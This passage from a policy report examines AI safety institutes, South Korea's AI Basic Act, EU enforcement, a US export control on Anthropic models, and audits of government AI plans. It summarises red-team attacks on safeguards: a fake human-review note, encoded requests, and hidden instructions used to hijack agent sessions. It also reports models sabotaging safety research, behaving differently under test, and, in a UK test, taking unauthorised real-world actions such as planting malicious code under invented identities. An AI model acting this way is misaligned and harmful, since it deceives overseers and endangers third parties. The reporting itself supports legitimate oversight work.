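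The hospital case shows how the institute's role relates to the minister's. The company's chest-scan model is probably far too small for Article 32 to apply, but it would count as high-impact AI if hospitals used it for diagnosis. The company would then have to prepare a risk management plan, ensure human supervision of the system and keep records of its safety measures.

Suppose the institute tests the model and gets it to repeat a patient's record. The evaluators can tell the company and warn the science ministry. They can't enter the company's offices, demand its training records or stop hospitals from using the model, so they rely on the ministry to act on the finding. Ministry officials can enter the offices and demand the records under Article 40 if they suspect a breach, and the minister can then give an order.

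The privacy commission might pose a greater risk to the company. In February 2025 the commission announced a temporary halt to new downloads of DeepSeek's app over suspected breaches of privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### A year without fines

Companies already have duties under the act, but the Ministry of Science and ICT isn't fining them yet if they disobey an order. In November 2025 it announced a grace period of at least one year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, and said it would help companies meet their duties during that time. Fines therefore can't start before late January 2027.

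There was a case for delaying fines. Lee cites a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups didn't feel ready to comply, and ITIF had also asked for a period of warnings before fines. But Lee argues against extending the grace period, and would rather phase in the rules by fixed dates and raise the penalties. Even after the grace period ends, large companies won't worry much about a maximum fine of 30 million won.

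Reputation may matter more to such a company than the fine. It could lose hospital contracts worth billions of won if it were publicly ordered to stop using an unsafe model. The institute's evidence would therefore put some indirect pressure on the company, provided the minister was willing to act on it in public.

### What the European AI Office can do

The EU's AI Office works on the same kinds of models as the safety institutes, but it also enforces a law. Araujo and colleagues already treated it as a different kind of body in 2024, when it had €46.5 million in setup funding. For general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, the EU's AI Act allows the following:

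- The Commission, acting through the office, can require a developer to supply documents and information.
- If those aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model, with outside experts if it wants them, and demand access for that purpose.
- The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access.

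Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models comply if they were on the market before the duties began. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Even €15 million is more than 850 times the Korean maximum. Lee compares Korea's fines with a European maximum of €35 million, but that amount is for prohibited uses of AI.

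The EU's rules also cover more models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and so needs extra safety measures, if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a tenth of the figure in Korea's draft decree. The EU's duties took effect more than five months before Korea's, which began in January 2026. This weakens the claim, which Asia News Network attributes to Korean officials, that Korea's legal safety duties for frontier AI were the first in the world.

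In the hospital case, the European rules would help most if the company had built its product on someone else's large model. If the leak came from that model, the AI Office could demand an explanation from its developer, while the Korean institute could only ask for one.

The office still needs staff who can understand a developer's reply. Europe's law gives the office a right to examine a model, but a developer with a thousand engineers can comply while revealing very little to an examiner who doesn't know what to ask. Rost argues that even full access to a model and its training records doesn't solve the problem of models that behave differently when they are being tested.

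### Should the testers also be the regulators?

Supporters of separation think companies will tell a tester things they would hide from a regulator. A developer that gives a regulator an unfinished model may be handing over evidence against itself, so its lawyers will limit access to what the law requires. The same developer could show a weakness to a separate institute and ask for help. Kim Myung-joo made this sort of offer when the institute opened, promising a "collaborative institution" that would help Korean companies reduce risks to their competitiveness, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

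The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies will share something with a body that can't punish them, but not that they would have shared less with a regulator, which could have demanded access. The argument that companies share more with a body that can't punish them is strongest for information a regulator wouldn't know to ask about, such as a strange result that a developer has just noticed and doesn't understand.

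Separating the institute from the regulator may also make it easier to hire experts. People who are good at breaking models' safeguards can earn far more at an AI company, but an institute can offer them interesting research and early access to models. A regulator would also need them to write formal notices, preserve evidence and perhaps defend decisions in court, so it may struggle to fill the post. Still, Korea's institute has only six technical evaluators even though it does no regulatory work, so pay and freedom in hiring probably matter more.

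The objection to separation is that a finding binds nobody. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which requires somebody to be able to see what an organisation is doing, make it explain itself, and impose consequences if the explanation isn't good enough. A safety institute can help with the first if the developer agrees, and it can ask for an explanation, but it can't impose consequences.

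Medical regulators have the full set of powers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence on AI devices before they go on sale, collects reports of problems afterwards, and can order changes or withdraw its permission. Rost counts more than 1,250 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology, the chest-scan model's field. Makers share their data with the agency because they can't sell their devices otherwise, which is some evidence against the idea that companies share only with bodies that can't hurt them. But most of these devices do one narrow job, and reviewers can check how well they do it. A model that writes software, answers medical questions and plans holidays is much harder to approve or reject as a whole.

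Araujo and colleagues note that critics also worry that closeness to companies makes testers less impartial. An institute that needs a company's permission for its next test has a reason to soften its report on the last one. Its staff may also hope to work for the company one day. A regulator's staff may have the same hope, but the regulator can require the next test without the company's permission.

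A testing body that is separate from the regulator can still have the power to demand information without the power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can compel airlines to produce evidence but can't write aviation rules or fine anyone. This lets its engineers concentrate on finding the cause of a crash. When the board sends a safety recommendation to the transport department, the department must reply within 90 days and say what it intends to do, so officials have to account for any recommendation they ignore.

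An AI safety institute could work in the same way. It would have a legal right to test the most capable models, and the science ministry would have to publish a reply to each serious finding by a fixed date. One drawback is that some companies would share less openly once the law required them to share. South Korea already makes a ministry draw up a plan when the National AI Strategy Committee recommends a change. It could attach a similar duty to the institute's findings without turning evaluators into inspectors.

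### When one ministry promotes AI and hosts the tester

The science ministry has a large stake in the success of Korean AI. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in developing a homegrown model, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). It also enforces the safety rules, and Article 12 puts the safety institute under it.

If the institute found that this homegrown model helped people make weapons, the finding would embarrass the ministry that paid for the model. The minister would have to decide whether to investigate the ministry's own partner. This conflict of interest could matter even if nobody suppressed the result. An official could ask for more tests or suggest that the institute start with a foreign model, and either request would sound reasonable.

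From the beginning, the institute's supporters expected it to help industry. SPRi, a Korean institute for software policy, wrote in September 2024 that the new body should support the safe use of AI without hindering private innovation. That aim is reasonable, since a company that learns about a dangerous fault before release avoids a scandal. But the two goals conflict when a test would delay a product that the ministry badly wants released.

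Critics can also point to the ministry's spending. Its plans for 2027 give more than 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion to safety and trust, a 224-fold gap, according to figures that another member of parliament obtained and 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ratio exaggerates the neglect, because computer chips cost far more than evaluators. Other governments' spending is a fairer comparison, and Britain gives its institute nearly 14 times as much as Korea does.

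Other countries have similar conflicts. The American institute now has "innovation" in its name and belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. The agency that hosts Japan's institute answers to the industry ministry. The European Commission both funds AI development and enforces the AI Act. Britain's institute is now in the prime minister's office alongside the AI Taskforce, which wants public services to use more AI.

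Housing the institute in ETRI gives it a little distance from the ministry's officials, but ETRI depends on the same ministry and does its own AI research. Kim Myung-joo told 김 that safety institutes are attracting international attention as "objective" national bodies. The Korean institute's objectivity would be easier to believe if it could publish unfavorable results about a state-funded model without asking permission.

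Korea has separated promotion from regulation before. Until 2011 its science ministry both promoted nuclear research and regulated nuclear safety. After the Fukushima disaster, the government gave the safety work to a separate commission. AI hasn't had an accident on that scale, and a small institute might get even less attention on its own than it does now. It would also need its own lawyers, accountants and computers, which it can share with ETRI if it stays there.

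Members of parliament now want different changes. Lee Jeong-heon wants the institute to be independent, which would make the evidence more trustworthy but leave the decision with the minister. Kim Sung-won, an opposition member, introduced a bill on 3 August 2026 that would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. It was one of nine bills introduced in about six weeks to amend the AI Basic Act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Kim's bill would give the state more power over dangerous models, but the state would still need more than six evaluators to identify them.

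## Have safety institutes changed decisions about AI models?

Safety institutes have helped AI companies strengthen their models' safeguards, but no public record shows an institute stopping a release that a developer wanted. The clearest case of a government taking a model away from its users is the US export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The commerce secretary imposed the control after a warning from Amazon, and the American institute's tests seem to have mattered mainly in the decision to lift it.

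### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The best-documented fixes concern Anthropic's classifiers in 2025, which are smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and a model's answers and block anything that looks dangerous. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave government researchers early safeguards, models at several stages of development and internal security information. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

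In one attack, testers from the American and British institutes added a note to a request falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. The classifier let the request through, and Anthropic fixed the weakness. In another, the testers encoded harmful conversations so that the classifier didn't recognise them, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking just one code. Because the testers had early versions, the company could make changes like these before customers depended on the system.

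The American institute, CAISI, also found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI's engineers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with hidden instructions to the model. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The product was already on the market, so the test improved it but did not affect its release.

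Both accounts come from the companies, but they are believable because each describes a specific weakness and a specific fix. However, neither company was resisting, because Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for help finding flaws and had an interest in fixing them.

Companies also choose much of what the public learns about these tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the American and British institutes among the outside testers of its o3 model, and says they received early versions and final release candidates. OpenAI reports their findings "where possible and relevant". If an institute raised a serious concern that OpenAI thought irrelevant, the public might never learn of it.

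### Findings that didn't stop a release

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its Mythos Preview model to the public, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It instead gave a group of technology and security companies access, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair the flaws first. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* considers whether this was a publicity stunt, and cites an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) as evidence that the danger was real.

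The institute's confirmation of Anthropic's reasons for caution was useful, since a company can profit from describing its own product as frighteningly powerful. But Anthropic itself decided to hold the model back.

In June the British institute found that the next version, Mythos 5, was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Anthropic published the result in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

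Anthropic released the model anyway, offering Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, to everyone. The safeguards block dangerous requests about subjects such as biology and cyberattacks. Such requests are a separate problem from a model interfering with safety research. Anthropic may have had good reason to proceed, because seven times a very small number can still be small. The case shows that an institute can get an unflattering result into a developer's own document, but that publishing the result doesn't oblige the developer to delay release.

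### The export control on Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the plan several times and nobody objected. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called too.

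Anthropic says officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down at 1 p.m. on Friday. A formal letter followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

#### Who decided, and under what law

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, which told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreigner access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

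Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

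Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had controlled AI models' weights, or parameters, in a rule it later stopped enforcing, but it had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely wasn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some members thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

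The government didn't publish the letter or its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) describes such letters as fairly routine for computer chips bound for China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It also notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

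#### Whose technical assessment?

The order was based on evidence from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was dangerous. When the company repeated the work, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had given her the report and had good reason to look for a sympathetic reader, but other researchers could check the comparison with weaker models.

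A source familiar with the government's thinking disagreed, telling Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. By that account, officials were judging the company's attitude as well as its model.

Axios, Mayer Brown and Anthropic describe how the order came about, and none mentions a prior assessment by CAISI. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. It may have given unreported advice, but there was little time for testing between Thursday night and Friday afternoon.

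#### How the control ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests for help with ordinary programming more often. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

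CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards during those 18 days. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI "approved" the new ones before the controls were lifted, and quotes Lutnick saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". CAISI could supply the analysis, but only the department could withdraw the licence requirement, so the deciding approval was Lutnick's.

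By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the safeguards in place on 12 June were already strong, and the researchers' evidence doesn't show why the order was necessary. It would help explain why Lutnick felt able to end the order, because a minister who has publicly called something a national security threat needs a respectable reason to change course, and a favourable test by the government's own experts provides one.

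The commerce department clearly passes the fourth test of authority, which requires a recorded case of overruling someone who objected. Anthropic resisted, the department overruled it, and the company changed its product. CAISI doesn't pass on the same evidence, because it didn't start the dispute or have the power to settle it.

The order may still have made CAISI more influential. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, help from its engineers and a large allocation of computing power. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. On 26 June another developer said that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Testing remains legally voluntary, but companies that refuse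 it now know that the government can issue such an order within an afternoon.

*New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that when Ha Jeong-woo took over as vice-chair of Korea's AI committee in August, he cited the American control on Mythos 5 as a reason for Korea to keep building its own advanced models. Ha had supported that policy before the American decision.

### A British test that went wrong

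On 4 August 2026, UK AISI published a report on a failure in its own testing. In a cybersecurity challenge, it had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it had run the challenge 122 times while the models had access to the real internet. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model with some of its safeguards off took the other two.

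According to Ticong, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. The person refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

In response to this finding, the institute stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. In October the company published its own analysis of the model's behaviour alongside an independent report. These changes all concern how people test models, and none of them kept a model from customers.

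The episode is also evidence that the institute is independent. Its report embarrassed both Anthropic, whose cooperation it needs, and its own staff, who had left the internet connected.

### Releases that Britain's institute didn't test

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving the British institute access first, though comparable American organisations did have access. The Financial Times broke the story, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

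Anthropic gave no reason for skipping the tests, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. There is no evidence that it was punishing the institute for the embarrassing report published four weeks before the release, and a more likely explanation soon emerged.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6. According to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House's cyber office had asked both companies to keep the models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The policy could also explain the case of Mythos 5.1. It is harder to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra, which the British institute tested before its release at about the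 same time, unless American officials had already finished testing that model.

In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That looks like a large improvement, and outside institutes exist to check such claims. An institute can still find problems after a release, but by then customers are already exposed to them.

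The British institute's size, budget and closeness to the prime minister didn't help when another government asked the companies to wait. Korea's much smaller institute has even less bargaining power.

### What private evaluators get

While Britain's institute was losing access, companies began inviting private evaluators into their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. It also argues that the danger depends on the company's procedures and monitoring as well as on the model. An outsider who only sends questions to a finished chatbot learns little about those procedures or that monitoring.

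In October Anthropic gave equipment, a workspace and access similar to an employee's to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be accountable without publishing secrets that could help attackers or competitors. In November OpenAI admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on more limited terms, which it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

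| Evaluator | Access | Who publishes | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | METR | Non-public information, though METR may disclose that it made cuts |
| Four groups at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each group | Each group | Confidential information; it can also request a delay |
| Britain's AISI | Whatever the company submits | AISI, and the companies in their system cards | The whole model |

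*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, explains that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. The first results show that the same is not true of the evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because that evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much they have to take on trust.

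METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic, which held that its mid-July models hadn't crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. An evaluator that needed Anthropic's approval to publish might have kept that doubt to itself. However, the company still decides whether a threshold calls for action.

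OpenAI's programme is more restrictive for outside reviewers. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or control. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. Otherwise, a company could advertise an outside review without revealing how little the reviewers saw.

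Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible evaluators.

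Funding is another difficulty for independent evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. It is working with the consulting firm Accenture on evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

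Taxpayers fund state institutes, so their funding creates fewer conflicts of interest, and they can use a government's secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Private evaluators working inside a company can see more of how it makes decisions. Both kinds of evaluator need the company's invitation, and neither can stop it from releasing a model.

### The international network

Institutes from ten governments, including South Korea's, formed an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. If they agreed on how to test models, a developer wouldn't have to satisfy ten sets of evaluators, and a small institute could rely on a larger one's results.

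The institutes' joint tests have mostly been about how to test models. The first used Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta, to see whether several institutes could run the same tests and compare results. Singapore led a second, which tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Korean. The models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. In a third, in 2025, the institutes tested agents for fraud, leaks of private information and cyberattacks.

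The work on languages is practically useful to Korea, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean, and American evaluators are unlikely to notice. But these exercises weren't designed to decide whether a model was fit for release. The first two used models that were already public, so their results couldn't affect the decision to release those models.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The old name included "AI Safety Institutes", which no longer suited the American and British members. The new name describes the network's work fairly well.

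There is no public sign that a regulator has based a decision on the joint results. The European AI Office is the most likely to do so, since the EU belongs to the network, but its enforcement powers are only a few months old. A shared method could also help the office indirectly, by making it harder for a developer to dismiss an unwelcome result by calling the test badly designed.

Membership in the same network doesn't guarantee that institutes will cooperate. The American and British institutes are both members, but the White House still asked companies to withhold their new models from the British one.

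### Why influence is hard to prove

An institute's greatest success might never become public. Suppose its evaluators privately warn a developer that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, and the developer postpones the release from April to June to work on safeguards. The public sees the June release but never learns of the delay. The institute has reason to keep quiet, since announcing the delay would annoy the developer and describing the weakness would help anyone who wants to exploit it.

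A company may also act because it expects its model to be tested. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It may have done so partly because it knew outsiders would attack the model, but it had strong reasons of its own to avoid a disaster.

The opposite mistake is to credit institutes with fixes that companies would have made anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI employ people to attack their own models, and those people might have found the same flaws soon after. Both sides have reason to emphasize the institute's role, because a developer can reassure customers by mentioning a government test, and an institute can cite the weaknesses it found when it seeks a bigger budget.

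More detailed system cards would help. For each outside test, a developer could report which version of the model was tested, how many days the testers had, what they found, what the company changed and whether the testers tried again afterwards. It could report all of this without giving the technical details of an attack.

Anthropic came fairly close to this in its account of Fable 5's return, which described the weakness, the new classifier, the share of attempts the classifier blocked and the second round of government tests. Anthropic had not needed to publish that much to release the model on 9 June. It published these details after the government had forced it to withdraw the model from all customers for more than two weeks.

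## What have audits and studies found about similar bodies and plans?

Auditors and researchers in the United States, the European Union and France have found that governments often leave central AI plans unfinished, and that the bodies in charge may not know how much of the work is done. Research on older science and innovation councils suggests that having the prime minister as chair helps but isn't enough. None of this evidence shows what ministries would have done without a central body.

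### Did American agencies do what the law required?

Nobody has published a completion rate for Korea's master plan, but *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) calculates one for three American AI policies that bind federal agencies: two executive orders from Donald Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The Stanford researchers listed every requirement the policies placed on government bodies, then searched in October and November 2022 for public evidence that each had been met.

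| Source of the duty | Done | Unknown | Not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on American leadership in AI | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

The researchers could therefore confirm about 27% of the requirements. (The paper's main text gives 11 as done, but its percentages and detailed tables give 12.)

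The other 73% is not a count of requirements that agencies failed to meet. The researchers generally counted a requirement as "not done" if its deadline had passed and they found no sign of something that ought to be public. For example, the Act told the White House budget office to issue a memorandum by October 2021 on how agencies should buy and use AI. Agencies would need to see the memorandum to follow it, so its absence a year later was good evidence that it didn't exist.

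"Unknown" usually meant that nobody had to publish anything about the requirement. For example, the 2020 order expected agencies to take part in committees promoting trustworthy AI, but an official could have attended every meeting without leaving a public record. The true completion rate could be anywhere from 27%, if agencies met none of the 26 unknown requirements, to 84%, if they met all of them.

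The researchers counted work as done even when agencies finished it late, including a memorandum on regulating AI that the budget office issued about 16 months after its deadline.

According to the detailed tables, agencies had demonstrably met just over a quarter of the requirements both with deadlines (7 of 26) and without them (5 of 19). All seven confirmed failures were requirements with deadlines. For those without deadlines, the researchers could either confirm success or reach no conclusion. This suggests that deadlines are more useful for exposing failures than for preventing them, although the numbers are small and the two groups contain different kinds of work.

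Agencies also missed an April 2022 deadline to publish plans for following the budget office's memorandum on buying and using AI, because the office still hadn't issued the memorandum. Korea's plan has the same weakness wherever ministries must wait for the committee to finish its part.

#### Five plans from 41 agencies

The 2019 order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. By November 2022, 18 months after the deadline, only five of the 41 agencies that the researchers checked had done so.

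Even those five varied widely. The energy department wrote "None" under every heading. The health department listed 11 laws it could use to regulate AI, four actions it was planning and ten barriers, including data silos and concerns about health privacy law. A count of finished documents would treat both plans as complete, though only the health department's would help someone trying to train a model on hospital scans.

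Nobody had announced which agencies the duty covered. The researchers asked a member of the White House committee responsible for deciding this and got no answer, so they drew up their own list. Some of the 36 agencies without a plan may not have needed one.

The 2020 order required most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of the AI they used. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 had no inventory, though many of them may have had nothing to list. Among 49 where an earlier study had found AI in use or on trial, 23 had no inventory. The existing inventories had gaps. For example, the border agency's facial recognition system was missing from its department's list, although the agency had a public website about it.

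#### Why did so little happen?

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of technical staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. This is an inference, because they searched for documents and didn't measure staffing. They also mention other explanations, such as that agencies may have doubted the 2020 order would last because Trump signed it after losing that year's election.

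Pressure seems to help. After the researchers released their first results in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or explained why they had none. All but one of the agencies known to have published an inventory belonged to a group whose finances the White House budget office supervises especially closely. That fits the idea that controlling money gives a central body authority. But the group also includes the largest departments, which have more staff and attract more attention from journalists.

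Congress had by then made the inventory requirement law. Joe Biden's administration later told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and Stanford HAI and RegLab (2025) assessed whether agencies had done so, written compliance plans and asked for the necessary money. The researchers also interviewed chief AI officers anonymously, which can reveal problems that a search of websites misses. Werner (2025), in *U.S. Federal AI Governance Sees Progress but Faces Key Challenges, Report Finds*, summarises the result as significant progress with persistent problems in leadership, compliance and resources.

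Trump revoked Biden's order the same month. The budget office has since issued new instructions that encourage agencies to remove barriers to AI but also require them to manage the risks of high-impact systems, according to the Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation*. The earlier duties were not in force long enough for a fair test.

### The EU's coordinated plan

The European Commission had a harder job than a national committee because it was trying to coordinate 27 governments it couldn't command. Its Coordinated Plan on AI of December 2018 contained 43 measures for the Commission and 17 for the member states, and it revised the plan in 2021.

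The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) concluded that the Commission and the member states had not coordinated their measures effectively. The auditors examined documents, interviewed officials and surveyed the 27 national authorities responsible for AI policy, 20 of which replied. They also interviewed the authorities of Belgium, Finland and Spain. If the seven that didn't reply were the least interested in the plan, the survey may make cooperation look better than it was.

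#### A target that the EU met

The plan aimed for €20 billion of public and private investment in AI from 2018 to 2020, and then €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission had no documented analysis to justify these figures and didn't specify how to measure progress towards them or how much each country should contribute. Only nine of the 20 authorities that replied had a target for public spending on AI over several years.

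The EU exceeded its first target, but the gap between American and European investment more than doubled over the same period, and the Commission left the later target unchanged. Because the plan's purpose was to make Europe competitive, meeting the target did little to show whether the plan was working. Korea's aim of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers could run into the same difficulty, since the result depends as much on other countries' progress as on its own.

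The auditors and the Commission also disagreed about national strategies. Under the plan, every country was to publish one by June 2019. Only ten had done so by then, and five of those had published theirs before the plan existed. By mid-2023, four countries had none. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) counted the other 23 strategies as evidence that the plan had succeeded, even if some were late.

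A common deadline may well have led a reluctant government to write a strategy. But the plan can't have prompted the five strategies that came before it, and some of the later ones would probably have appeared anyway, since governments outside the EU were publishing strategies too.

#### Who was checking?

The plan's only coordinating body was a group of experts from the member states. It had no comprehensive high-level mandate and no terms of reference, and the Council, where national ministers meet, didn't follow up on its work. Apart from some projects on AI infrastructure, the group didn't discuss the plan's research agenda, although research was the largest part of public support for AI. A second Commission group was working on digital research strategy, but the two groups didn't coordinate.

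The Commission had promised annual reviews of the plan, but neither it nor the expert group carried them out. The Commission wrote one internal report, in 2022, which covered some of its own actions and none of the recommendations to member states. It showed that 20 of the 38 actions due by the end of that year were late. The Commission's research centre compared national strategies for three years, but the Commission discontinued this work and no comparison appeared in 2023.

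The auditors thought the Americans had organised this better. They praised a permanent White House committee, set up in 2018, which had clear terms of reference and coordinated agencies' research. But the same committee never published the list of agencies that had to write AI plans, and it delivered a report on cloud computing about 16 months late. Lawrence and colleagues also found that agencies had made AI a priority in their research budgets, so the committee seems to have done better at coordinating research than at getting agencies to examine their own rules.

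The auditors recommended that the Commission agree on national investment targets with the member states by the end of 2024 and monitor the plan regularly from 2025. The Commission had already started work with the OECD on a new monitoring system in 2023, and it opened the AI Office in February 2024.

In November 2024, national finance ministers approved a response, the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). The Council agreed that research funding needed measurable targets, but didn't want them to create additional burdens for member states. Any useful monitoring creates some work for the people it monitors, so a reluctant government could easily object to it on those grounds.

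### Could France's coordinator steer the ministries?

France appointed a national coordinator for AI in 2018. The coordinator first worked in a department under the prime minister, then moved to the economy ministry's directorate for business in March 2020. The coordinator's staff consisted mainly of one deputy.

France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, examined about 20 organisations and interviewed around 50 people in depth for its second review of the national AI strategy, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The organisations could respond to the draft findings before publication, which makes simple factual errors less likely. The auditor found that more than 20 bodies were involved in running the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022, and that some had no clearly defined role.

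The budget shows how far the strategy moved from its original design.

| Part of the strategy, 2018–2022 | Planned, € million | Committed, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
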